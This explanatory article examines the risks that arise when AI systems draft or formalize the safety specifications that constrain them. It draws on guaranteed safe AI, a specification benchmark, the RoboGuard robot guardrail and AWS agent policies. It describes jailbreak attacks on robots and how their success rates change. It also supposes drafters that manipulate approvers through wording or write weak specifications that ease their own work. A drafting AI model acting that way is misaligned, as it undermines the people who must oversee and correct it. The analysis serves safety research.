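# Conflict of interest when AI systems draft or formalize their own safety specifications

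## What does it mean for an AI system to write the specification it is checked against?

A safety specification states precisely, in a formal language, which behaviours or outcomes of a system are acceptable. An AI system writes its own safety specification when it produces some or all of the formal text that a program later checks its behaviour against. Engineers routinely write specifications for robots, drones and medical device software, where the setting is narrow. Specifications are much harder to write for AI systems that act in open-ended settings, so under some plans for safe AI, AI systems do part of the writing and people approve the result.

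The drafter is the AI system that proposes, translates or revises a specification. The constrained system is the AI system whose behaviour the specification will limit, and the approver is the person or body that accepts, amends or rejects the draft. The drafter and the constrained system may be the same model.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its bills under one rule: no more than £500 in any 24 hours to a payee added in the last 30 days, unless a person has approved. The rule guards against a fake supplier who gets onto the payee list and collects a large sum before anybody notices. A clerk could follow the rule as written, but a program that has to prove that the agent obeys it needs the rule in a formal language.

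### The world model, the specification and the verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches, called guaranteed safe AI, that aim at a quantitative guarantee of safety, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure. The family has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the payments agent, it would cover the ledger, the payee list, the clock, and what the bank does with an instruction after the agent sends it. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that checks whether the agent meets the specification relative to the world model, and gives a proof or a bound.

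In the formal definition, a policy π is how the agent chooses its next action from everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. Using a set lets the model leave some things open, such as how a person will behave. A specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number lies in a permissible range. For the payments agent, ψ(π, m) could be the lowest probability, across everything the world model allows, that the agent never breaks the rule, and a full proof would show that this probability is 1.

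ψ is the only part of this calculation that reflects what the company meant by its rule. If ψ is wrong, the verifier's answer is still correct about ψ, but not necessarily about the rule the company intended. Ji and Xu write in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing* that a formally verified program "is only as correct as its specifications".

The world model can be wrong too, but that error is easier to handle. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the proof covers a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and switching to a backup if any appear. But a specification contains no predictions that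 data from the ledger could contradict, so somebody has to notice that it permits the wrong things.

The verifier, by contrast, requires little trust. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, however hard it was to find, so people don't need to understand the AI system or the proof. They then mainly have to judge the world model and the specification for themselves.

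Specifications can be wrong even when AI plays no part in writing them. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) examines a cryptographic library that its developer, Cryspen, presents as formally verified. One function in the formal specification returned 832 for an input where the published standard requires 0, because its author had used the rounding constant from a neighbouring function. The error had been there for eighteen months. The case should be interpreted with some care because Symbolic Software was in open dispute with Cryspen, and because the build process had accepted the proofs linking code to specification without running them. The code was correct, so a real attempt at the proof would have failed and exposed the mismatch. If the code had contained the same wrong constant, the proof could have succeeded.

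### The payments rule as a formula

A faithful formal version of the payments rule needs two abbreviations. Write new(p, t) if the company added payee p no more than 30 days before time t. Write U(p, t) for the set of payments to p that the agent made in the 24 hours up to t and that no person had approved. The rule is then:

$$\forall p\;\forall t:\quad \mathrm{new}(p,t)\;\Rightarrow\;\sum_{i\,\in\,U(p,t)}\mathrm{amount}(i)\;\le\;500$$

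The formula limits unapproved payments to each new payee to a total of £500 in any 24-hour window. The sign ∀ means "for every", so the formula begins "for every payee p and every time t". The arrow means "if the left side holds, the right side must hold", which confines the limit to new payees. The sign Σ adds up the amounts of all payments i in the set U(p, t), and the last part requires the total to be at most 500. Because t ranges over every moment, the window moves continuously instead of restarting at midnight.

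Rules like this are common in fraud detection. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) contains a specification that adds up payments to each recipient over a rolling 30 days and raises a flag when the largest total passes 10,000. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a limit of $10,000 on each user's withdrawals over 30 days. The MonPoly program reports violations in a log of past events and proves nothing about what an agent will do, but the formula has to be just as precise.

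Their example also shows how small a mistake in a specification can be. The letter i in the payments formula keeps payments separate, though it looks like incidental notation. MonPoly's logic works with sets, which count identical entries once, so without the i, two £300 payments to the same new supplier would count as £300. In an example from *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015), Bob withdraws 9 and 3, and later 3 again, and the formula gives a total of 12 instead of 15. The later tool paper adds a marker for the moment of each withdrawal and warns that the formula would capture the policy incorrectly without it. Even the corrected example is inconsistent, since the paper gives the window as [0, 30) in the formula and [0, 30] in the file for the tool, and these differ on withdrawals exactly thirty days apart.

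Programmers often state a specification in two parts. A precondition is what a program may assume about its input, and a postcondition is what it must guarantee about its output. Sergey gives the usual reading in *Velvet*: a program that starts in a state satisfying the precondition will not crash, and if it finishes, its final state will satisfy the postcondition. A proof therefore doesn't cover cases in which the precondition fails. One of Sergey's examples has the precondition x < 18 and the postcondition y ≥ 0, which both "set y to 18 − x" and "set y to 5" meet. For the agent's payment routine, the precondition might be that the payee list records every date correctly, and the postcondition that the £500 limit still holds after the payment. In discussing the translation of program code, Dalrymple and colleagues put preconditions in the world model, which fits their role as assumptions.

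A larger example is lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents built and proved correct. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, one of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. A weekend of automated attacks, with more than 105 million test runs, found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a good result for verification. The attacks did find two bugs in places where the verifier had nothing to check. One was in a part of the library that opens archive files, for which nobody had stated any theorem. The other was in the runtime, the underlying software that every such proof assumes to be correct.

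### From ordinary language to formal language

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. According to Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, the term dates from 2018 and first referred to mathematics, where it meant turning textbook statements into a form that a proof-checking program accepts. It has since spread to logic, planning and software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in software the task includes inferring preconditions and postconditions from descriptions, tests or code, and that the particular danger is a weak or vacuous specification. Both kinds can pass the verifier, even though a weak specification accepts behaviour that its writers meant to forbid and a vacuous one accepts every behaviour, or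 nearly every one.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct translation by comparing the behaviours that the user intends to allow with those that the formula admits. The formula is sound if it admits only intended behaviours, complete if it admits all of them, and correct if it is both. An unsound payments formula is a weak specification that lets through a payment the company meant to stop, while an incomplete one blocks a payment the company meant to allow. No program can make this comparison directly, because only the user knows which behaviours are intended.

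Mensfelt and colleagues deal with the same gap by separating two standards. One, which they call E, defines what it means for the informal and formal texts to have the same meaning. The other, V, is a test that a computer can run and that approximates E. The quality of an automatic translation depends a good deal on how closely V matches E. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a training method for mathematics that illustrates what V can look like. One model translates informal statements and a second tries to prove the translations. A translation counts as correct once it has been proved and it helps to prove other statements, as its informal counterpart does. This test can catch some bad translations because a garbled theorem will often be false or useless, but a garbled payments rule may be easier to satisfy than the real one, in which case a successful proof is no evidence that the translation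 was right.

### Three jobs for a drafter

A drafter may translate a rule people wrote, propose a rule they had not thought of, or revise a rule already in force. How much it decides for itself depends heavily on which task it is doing.

Translation leaves the least discretion, though more than the word suggests. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes natural language as inherently ambiguous and therefore does not ask for a single authoritative translation. The payments rule is an example. Suppose a person approves a payment of £450 to a new supplier, and the agent then sends the same supplier £100 without asking. The formula above allows this because approved payments do not count towards the total. A stricter reading would count them and require a person to approve the £100 too. Or suppose the agent sends a payee £400 one hour before the payee's thirty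 days run out and another £400 one hour after. The formula allows this too, because the payee is no longer new when the second payment goes out. In both cases, the English sentence leaves open whether the second payment needs approval, and either choice is defensible.

The translator also chooses the vocabulary. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that any formalization in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", is relative to a set of formal terms, their intended meanings and a background theory. If "payee" means a bank account, a supplier with two new accounts can receive £1,000 in a day. If it means a company, the supplier can receive only £500, but the world model must record who owns which account. Still, the translator is constrained by a sentence that somebody else wrote, and an approver can compare the draft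 with it.

A proposed rule has no such sentence behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest new specifications and to criticise those that others propose, and one level on their scale of methods consists of specifications that AI synthesises and people audit. In the payments agent's case, ten new payees can together receive £5,000 a day without any breach, so a useful proposal might add a cap on the total to all new payees. Proposing rules is the job with the most discretion, because the drafter chooses each rule's subject, threshold and exceptions. It also chooses which dangers to leave off its list, and the approver sees only the list. The approver can judge whether a proposal is sensible and sufficient, but has no original against which to judge whether it is faithful.

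Revision falls somewhere between the two. Suppose the company's staff complain that the agent keeps stopping for approval on genuine invoices, and the drafter suggests exempting payments that match a purchase order. The approver can compare the new formula with the old one, and part of that comparison can be automated. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Here those cases would be the payments that the new version allows and the old one stops, and the approver can look at them one by one. The drafter's discretion is mostly in deciding which rules to reopen and what evidence to bring. These choices can add up, because a long run of small exemptions may take a rule some way from its original form, even if each looked reasonable when the approver accepted it.

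### Three relations between drafter and constrained system

The AI that writes a specification and the AI checked against it are most closely related when they are the same model. The company might ask the model that runs its payments agent to write the formula for the payments rule, perhaps in a separate session and with different instructions. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example. To replace old, insecure software, they imagine an AI "software engineer" that infers what the old code was for, works out the specification with the people concerned, and then writes the new program that has to meet it.

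The drafter and the constrained system may also be related models, meaning that they share a base model, training data or training methods, and so may share errors and dispositions. For example, the drafter might be an older version of the agent's model or a smaller model from the same developer. Unrelated models have no base model, training data or training methods in common. In practice, relatedness is probably a matter of degree, because unconnected developers may still train on much of the same public text.

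Any of the three jobs can be combined with any of the three relations, and the approver's task depends very much on the combination. The mildest case is perhaps an unrelated model translating a rule that people wrote. When the constrained system proposes its own rules, the approver has no original text to compare them with and no independent author to rely on.

A party has a conflict of interest when its own stake could distort a judgement it makes for others, whether or not it does. The drafter makes such judgements for the company when it decides what counts as a payee or when an approval is needed. If the drafter is also the system being constrained, those decisions determine how much freedom it will have to act. The verifier cannot correct for this, because it takes the specification as given. An earlier model of safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues credit to Eric Drexler, separated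 specification, problem-solving and the checking of solutions. Letting the constrained system draft its own specification recombines the first two. Whether an AI system can have a stake in the ordinary sense is disputed, but the arrangement calls for care even while that question is open, just as an auditor may not audit her own accounts even if she is honest.

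## What is gained when AI drafts a safety specification?

The main gain is coverage. People with the right training can write a sound formal rule for one narrow danger, such as a large payment to a fake supplier. Covering everything an AI agent might do wrong would take them far longer, and some dangers are hard to formalize at all. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Harm depends on many facts about the world, so the rule would need a very detailed world model, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful might need less detail, but someone would have to find out what the chatbot believes, which is difficult while its inner workings are opaque.

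The alternatives to writing a precise rule also have problems. One is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with the real concern. A company could use the number of payments its staff dispute as a proxy for fraud, but an agent that tries hard to keep disputes low might favour payments that nobody checks. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore think a specification may need to be highly accurate when it applies to a system that is good at planning. Another alternative is to learn people's preferences from data, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data, even in unlimited quantities, fit more than one set of preferences, and that the learned result is typically hard to interpret. An approver can at least read, question and change a drafted specification.

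### Where AI drafting falls on the scale of methods

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column below applies their levels to the payments agent.

| Level | Method | What it could mean for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No specification | The company sets no rule |
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition and preference | Staff look at some payments and say whether they seem safe |
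| 2 | A black-box AI system interprets a rule in ordinary language | A second model reads the £500 rule and decides whether each payment complies |
| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | An engineer writes the £500 formula |
| 4 | The rule is in logic, but neural networks supply some of its concepts | A formula limits "suspicious" payments, and a trained network decides which ones are suspicious |
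| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit all of them | A model drafts fifty rules about payees, limits and approvals, and staff check each one |
| 6 | People write comprehensive formal rules | Engineers write a full account of what the agent may do with money |
| 7 | The specification covers everything people might want, in all contexts | No realistic example exists |

People write the whole specification at levels 3 and 6. Level 3 covers a few properties that are fairly easy to express, while level 6 aims at comprehensive safety and takes a great deal of effort. On this ranking, a large set of audited AI drafts (level 5) is worth more than a few hand-written rules but less than a complete hand-written set, probably because an auditor can miss an error that a careful author would not have made.

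The ranking assumes that each method succeeds, so it does not address how likely each is to work. Level 5 also includes the audit by definition, so a company whose staff approve fifty rules without understanding them has not reached it, even though its documents would look the same.

An AI system can also help without writing the final text, by criticising a specification or comparing two candidates. For example, it could point out that the payments rule limits only payments to new payees. If a fraudster persuades the company to change the bank details of a supplier it has used for years, the payee is not new and the limit doesn't apply.

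Comparing candidate versions of a rule can also help the approver choose between them. Suppose one version counts payments over any 24 hours and another counts them over each calendar day. An AI system could show the approver a payment of £500 at 11 p.m. and another of £500 to the same payee at 1 a.m. The calendar-day version allows both payments and the other version doesn't, and the approver can decide which is right without reading either formula. However, this method finds only differences between versions. Both versions ignore changed bank details, so comparing them wouldn't reveal that gap.

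### Rules that few people could write unaided

Much of AI safety research uses reward functions, which score how well a system is doing. Safety specifications can also express properties that reward functions typically can't, and Dalrymple and colleagues list three kinds: claims in probabilistic temporal logic, counterfactual queries, and hyperproperties. Most companies employ nobody who can write these, so an AI that drafts them competently could make them much more widely available.

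A probabilistic temporal claim says how likely something is to happen within a certain time. For example, whenever the payments agent flags an invoice as suspicious, there should be at least a 99 per cent chance that a person reviews it within 24 hours:

$$\mathrm{flagged}\;\Rightarrow\;P_{\ge 0.99}\big[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 24}\;\mathrm{reviewed}\,\big]$$

Here F with the superscript means "at some point in the next 24 hours", and the formula must hold in every state the agent can reach. To check it, the verifier needs a world model that covers staff as well as software, including on weekends and holidays.

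A counterfactual claim compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, mentions an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Let H be the event that the company fails to pay its own staff this month, π the agent's policy, and π₀ the policy of doing nothing. The company could then require:

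$$P(H\mid\pi)\;-\;P(H\mid\pi_0)\;\le\;0.01$$

The agent may add at most one percentage point to the risk. A rule like this is fairer to the agent than a flat limit because it doesn't count risk that existed anyway. But how strict it is depends on what "doing nothing" means. If a clerk carries on paying the wages as before, the test is demanding. If nobody pays them, H is certain without the agent, so the agent can't increase the risk. Every agent then passes, and the specification is vacuous even though the formula hasn't changed.

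A hyperproperty is a requirement on several runs of a system considered together. The company might require that changing only the free-text note on an invoice never changes how much the agent pays, which would guard against suppliers who hide instructions to the agent in the note. A single run can't show whether the agent meets this requirement, because a violation is a difference between two runs.

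All three rules are short, and a model that knows the notation could draft them in seconds, but that doesn't reduce the approver's work by as much. A clerk can judge whether £500 is the right limit, but is much less likely to notice that a baseline in the world model has made a rule vacuous.

### Training a translator by proof

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe how one might use mathematics and computer science to train a system to translate and prove statements at an expert level. A language model first extracts definitions and statements from the existing literature and translates them into a formal language. It initially learns from a small set of human-verified translations and through cycle-consistency training, in which a model translates a text into the other language and back and learns from the mismatch. A separate model trains on existing formal proofs to learn to prove theorems.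 The two models then train together, the translator on translations that pass the test of proof and usefulness, and the prover on its successful proofs.

This loop could produce far more training data than people could check by hand. However, its test of correctness is indirect and can miss a translation that is true and useful but too weak. Suppose a textbook states that every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, and the translator writes that every such number has at least one. The weaker statement is true and helps with many other proofs, so the loop would detect the error only if some later proof needed uniqueness.

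Safety rules are harder still, because a rule is a decision and not a theorem. If the translator writes £5,000 where the company wrote £500, neither half of the test would reveal the mistake. The looser rule is at least as easy to prove, and no other results would stop working, whereas in mathematics a mistake often breaks other results.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that such a translator would raise few safety concerns because it would interact only with a theorem prover and know little outside mathematics and computer science. But drafting payment rules, for example, requires knowledge of suppliers, banks and fraud. The narrow training that makes the translator safe would also leave it poorly equipped for much of the drafting that people want from AI.

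### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the Safeguarded AI programme, whose plans show how the case for AI drafting has developed. According to Ammann, who directs the programme, its first thesis, in early 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI can bring economic benefits in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks what the AI does against a formal specification.

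According to Version 2.0, from May 2026, ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and verification because AI had progressed faster than the programme expected. The programme also turned towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had come to seem less likely. Ammann argues that AI agents now produce software much faster than people can verify it. Her example is a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

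As proof search grows, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so the parts that people still have to examine matter more. This is a reason to use AI on specifications, since there will be many more of them to write, but equally a reason to be careful about who writes them. An error in a proof does little harm if the checker rejects it, whereas an error in a specification affects every system that agents build to satisfy it.

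The programme therefore wants tools that help people write and examine specifications. Authoring tools would let people and AI systems develop specifications together, moving between ordinary language, diagrams and formal text. Elicitation tools would help people say what they want, including things they know but have never written down. In the payments case, a clerk might know that one supplier always sends two invoices in December. Auditing tools would show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, such as the two £400 payments on either side of a payee's thirtieth day. ARIA is describing tools it hopes to see built, so this is evidence of what the programme considers necessary, not of what works.

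Ammann also treats specifications as choices about acceptable risk, which the people affected need to see as legitimate. The programme is interested in ways for groups to deliberate about risk, and in bargaining methods that combine their preferences. Better translation cannot provide this legitimacy. Suppliers may have to wait for their money under the £500 rule, and even a perfect formal version of it could be written without giving them a say.

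The change of plan also affects the conflict of interest. A gatekeeper's specification limits the AI system itself. In the newer plan, many specifications would describe something that AI produces, such as a program or a chip design, so the agent that drafts one would not be restricting itself. But it may still have to write a program that meets the specification, and a weak specification makes that easier.

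### How well current models write specifications

Commercial tools already turn written policies into formal rules, but a benchmark measures this skill more clearly. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Each problem describes in ordinary language what a program should do. The models had to write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They could run the verifier and revise their drafts, within 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

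One of the simpler examples in the study is finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number is 20, the answer is position 1, counting from 0. A careless postcondition requires only that the list contain 20 at the returned position. It also accepts position 3, so a verifier could certify a program that returns the wrong answer.

A postcondition can also be too strict and reject correct programs. Strictness has the opposite effect in a precondition, where it leaves some valid inputs outside the guarantee. A precondition that is too loose requires the program to handle inputs that should never occur.

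Agarwal and colleagues checked for both kinds of error by turning each draft into code and running it on examples. They used an average of about 234 tests per problem, covering valid and invalid inputs and right and wrong outputs. Many tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A draft counted as correct only if it passed every test. With this method, no expert has to write a reference specification for each problem.

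| Model | Passed all tests | Passed all tests with valid inputs and right outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The best model's result is impressive for such a strict test. The three weakest models have open weights. Many of their drafts failed because of mistakes in using the Verus language, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with its notation.

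The gap between the two columns is more worrying for safety. About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex drafts that handled every valid case also accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. The models had seen only three sample tests for each problem, all of them valid. Similarly, a company that tested a drafted payments rule only on legitimate payments would learn little about what the rule fails to stop.

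Some drafts wrongly accepted pairs of numbers that share a factor greater than 1, although the problem required pairs whose greatest common divisor is 1. For example, a draft might require only that the two numbers are not both even. This condition correctly rejects 4 and 6 but accepts 9 and 15, which are both divisible by 3. It looks reasonable and gives the right answer for many pairs, so a quick review could easily miss the error.

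The difficulty of the underlying problems doesn't explain most of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems where each input had only one right output and GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. Evidently, a model that can do a task can't always state exactly what counts as doing it.

GPT-5.3-Codex also judged its own specifications. It approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, or about 26 per cent. It was useful as a critic because it caught roughly three in four, but an approver who relied on it alone would have accepted many bad drafts. The specifications constrained programs, not the model itself, so the model had no stake in them and the result measures only its competence.

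These figures may not carry over to safety. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But contest problems are easier to work from than most company policies, because their authors carefully state the permitted inputs and required outputs, and contestants have spent years finding the gaps. The tests are also finite, so some drafts that passed may still be wrong.

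### Objections to relying on AI drafters

Critics of guaranteed safe AI accept that AI is becoming good at proofs, but argue that the earlier steps of modelling the world and deciding what to specify are harder. The contest results only partly answer this objection. They show that AI is skilled at specifying small programs, whose inputs and outputs are all data, but not whether it could specify harm to a person or the safe operation of a power grid.

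A related objection is that an AI drafter that faithfully formalises existing rules also preserves the gaps that well-meaning people had no reason to exploit. Engineering rules for bridges work well because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule and still build a bad bridge. Defenders reply that a formal version is still an improvement, because anyone can check that a design follows it, and that specifications can include explicit assumptions about attackers. The reply is reasonable for known kinds of attack, but somebody has to think of an attack before the specification can cover it.

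The objection most relevant to drafting is about human psychology. Proponents intend guaranteed safe AI partly for systems that may be unsafe to deal with directly because they could model and exploit the people they talk to. Critics ask how anyone could write a specification against such exploitation without a sound mathematical model of the human mind, which does not exist. AI drafting adds to the difficulty because the approver has to read the draft, and a very capable drafter might learn which wording, examples or order of presentation makes approval more likely.

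Defenders recommend the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They exclude open-ended conversation because they doubt that anyone can specify its safety formally. This restriction limits the objection but doesn't remove it, since a person still has to approve the specification for the grid.

They also propose limiting what a powerful system can communicate. If a problem has exactly one correct solution, and a verifier can confirm that a solution is both correct and unique, the system can only give the answer or withhold it. That leaves it one bit of influence, too little for a hidden message. The idea is good for solving problems, but it doesn't carry over to drafting. Many different texts could serve as a payments specification, and no verifier can pick out the correct one, because it would need the specification to do so. The drafter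 is therefore still free to choose among those texts.

A more promising answer is to avoid full automation. Defenders of this approach want narrow AI systems that are skilled in the formal language to assist human experts, who stay in charge of the model and can audit all of it. Their reason is that the AI might make mistakes or deliberately deceive people. A narrow assistant would presumably be worse at manipulating people, but it might also be worse at drafting. Agarwal and colleagues tested only general-purpose models, so their results don't show how much skill a company would give up by choosing a narrow one.

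Some proponents also argue that complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident, so somebody will have to build them from explicit formal models. They add that if people don't do this, powerful AI systems will, and people may then have very little say in which properties the proofs guarantee. This is a good reason for people to start writing specifications now, with AI help where they need it. It doesn't support having AI write the specifications and people merely sign them, because people would then have just as little say.

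## Where do AI models already draft the rules that bind AI agents?

Language models already draft formal rules for robots and for software agents that move money or open customer records. People usually write the rule in ordinary language, and the model translates it into logic. In commercial products, an administrator can read the result before it takes effect. In one research system, the model writes new logic while the robot is moving, so nobody has time to read it.

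### RoboGuard

Some robots get their plans from a language model, which makes them vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do things it was trained to refuse. Earlier research showed that jailbreaks could make commercial robots drive into people or block emergency exits. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks each plan against formal rules before the robot carries it out.

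The robot's designer first writes a few rules in English. Most of the tests used three, covering privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. The designer also lists the robot's possible actions, such as going to a place or inspecting an object. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places, objects and the paths between them. RoboGuard gives the rules, the actions and the map to a language model that Ravichandran and colleagues call the "root of trust", because every later step relies on what it writes.

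The root of trust takes each rule in turn, reasons step by step about how it applies to the map, and writes constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Suppose the map shows a person in region 4. For the rule against physical harm, the model might write:

$$\mathrm{G}\;\neg\,\mathrm{goto}(\mathrm{region\ 4})$$

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to region 4. RoboGuard then joins the constraints for all n rules into a single specification, where ∧ means "and":

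$$\varphi_{\mathrm{safe}} = \varphi^{(1)} \wedge \varphi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi^{(n)}$$

In the next stage, an ordinary program, not a language model, turns φ_safe into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the proposed plan one action at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If it finishes in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the constraints and the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the program returns the constraints in place of the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output of this stage always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed. They acknowledge that the robot's safety then depends on whether φ_safe matches what the designer meant by safe.

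The drafter and the system it constrains are the same model here. Both the root of trust and SPINE, the planner in the tests, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with separate instructions and different information. GPT-4o also wrote the most effective jailbreaks and judged them during the attack.

The designer approves the English rules in advance, but no person approves the formulas. In one trial with a physical robot, the map at first contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraints and let the robot explore. When the robot found a person, RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away from that person. Waiting for human approval would have defeated the purpose, because the constraint had to be ready before the robot's next move.

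Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful request, including planting a bomb and secretly watching someone. They wrote ten versions of each request and ran each version in three simulated settings, for 210 runs per attack. RoboPAIR is an automated method that keeps revising a jailbreak until it works.

| Attack | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
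| Fixed script that presents the task as part of a film | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, told RoboGuard's decisions | not tested | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the map | not tested | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also shown the rules and formulas | not tested | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, shown all of these | not tested | 5.2% |

This is a very large reduction, and the robot still completed every harmless task. In the physical trials, RoboPAIR succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, although the 35 harmful requests were set in easier scenes than those in simulation. The paper's headline figure of under 3 per cent doesn't cover attackers who could read the formulas. They succeeded more often, presumably because they could look for actions that no formula ruled out.

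Because the program enforces φ_safe correctly, the remaining failures come from the drafting. In some scenes, for example, the root of trust had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. The quality of the drafting also depended on how the model worked. In an office building, with the same rules and enforcement program throughout, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the root of trust reasoned step by step, 12.8 per cent when it wrote the formulas straight away, and 25.7 per cent when it did so with more randomness in its output.

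The drafter also has some discretion over how strict to be. Its instructions ask for as many constraints as safety requires, but warn it against being too conservative. They also suggest a pattern for rules against blocking a place a:

$$\mathrm{G}\big(\mathrm{goto}(a)\Rightarrow \mathrm{F}\,\neg\,\mathrm{goto}(a)\big)$$

F means "at some later point", so a robot that goes to location a must eventually do something else. But the formula sets no deadline. A robot could stand in a fire exit for ten minutes before leaving and still satisfy it, so the specification is weak if the designer wanted the exit kept clear. People wrote the pattern, but a model that copies it will omit the deadline wherever it uses the pattern.

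### What shielding the drafter does

The root of trust, which drafts the constraints, never receives the user's text. It works only from the designer's rules and the map, so a user who insists that the robot is only acting in a film may persuade the planner but won't change the constraints. The user would then need to find a harmful plan that the constraints allow. This is a sensible precaution and the results suggest that it works, although anyone who can tamper with the map can still influence the constraints.

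Shielding does nothing about traits that the drafter and the planner share. If GPT-4o tends to overlook a certain danger, the planner may propose the dangerous action and the drafter may leave out the constraint that would have stopped it. A disposition that came from training would also be present in both copies without any message from a user. GPT-4o did both jobs in all these tests, so they include no comparison with an unrelated drafter. They show that a shielded copy of a model can restrain another copy that a user has misled, but not what happens when the model itself is the source of the problem.

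### Amazon's rules for business agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore Policy, a service that limits what a company's AI agents can do. Customers can write rules in plain English, and the service converts them into Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. When an agent tries to use a tool, such as a program that issues refunds, a gateway checks the request against the company's rules and blocks it unless a rule permits it. The service left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

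AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway exists because an agent's language model can make things up or obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. A company should therefore treat the model as untrusted and not let it enforce its own limits. This argument covers only enforcement. A language model may still write the limits, and AWS doesn't name that model in its description of the process. A company that builds its agent on a model AWS offers therefore can't tell from this description whether the model drafting the limits is the same as the agent's model, related to it or unrelated.

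A simple Cedar rule for the payments agent could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the rule permits any payment of up to £500. The rule is easy to read, but it is much weaker than the company's because it doesn't limit how many such payments the agent can make. The company couldn't fix this in Cedar, which evaluates one request at a time and keeps no running total.

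AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* also advises customers on how to phrase the English version. It warns against permitting transfers when the amount is "reasonable", recommending a stated figure instead, and against ambiguous conditions such as "A or B and C". This advice reduces the model's discretion in drafting, because the model has to fill every gap the customer leaves.

After the model writes a draft, one program checks that the tools and inputs mentioned in the draft exist. Another, Cedar Analysis, turns the draft into a mathematical formula and looks for logical faults. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists these faults as rules that are too permissive, rules that are too strict and conditions that nothing can satisfy. The service sends any errors back to the model to help it correct the draft.

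AWS's examples are all extreme. One rule permits a bulk discount when the customer orders at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. Another permits a refund only if the customer's membership is both gold and platinum, which is impossible. The analysis can also find conflicts between rules. If one rule allows gold customers refunds below $100 and another forbids them refunds below $500, the prohibition takes precedence and the permission has no effect.

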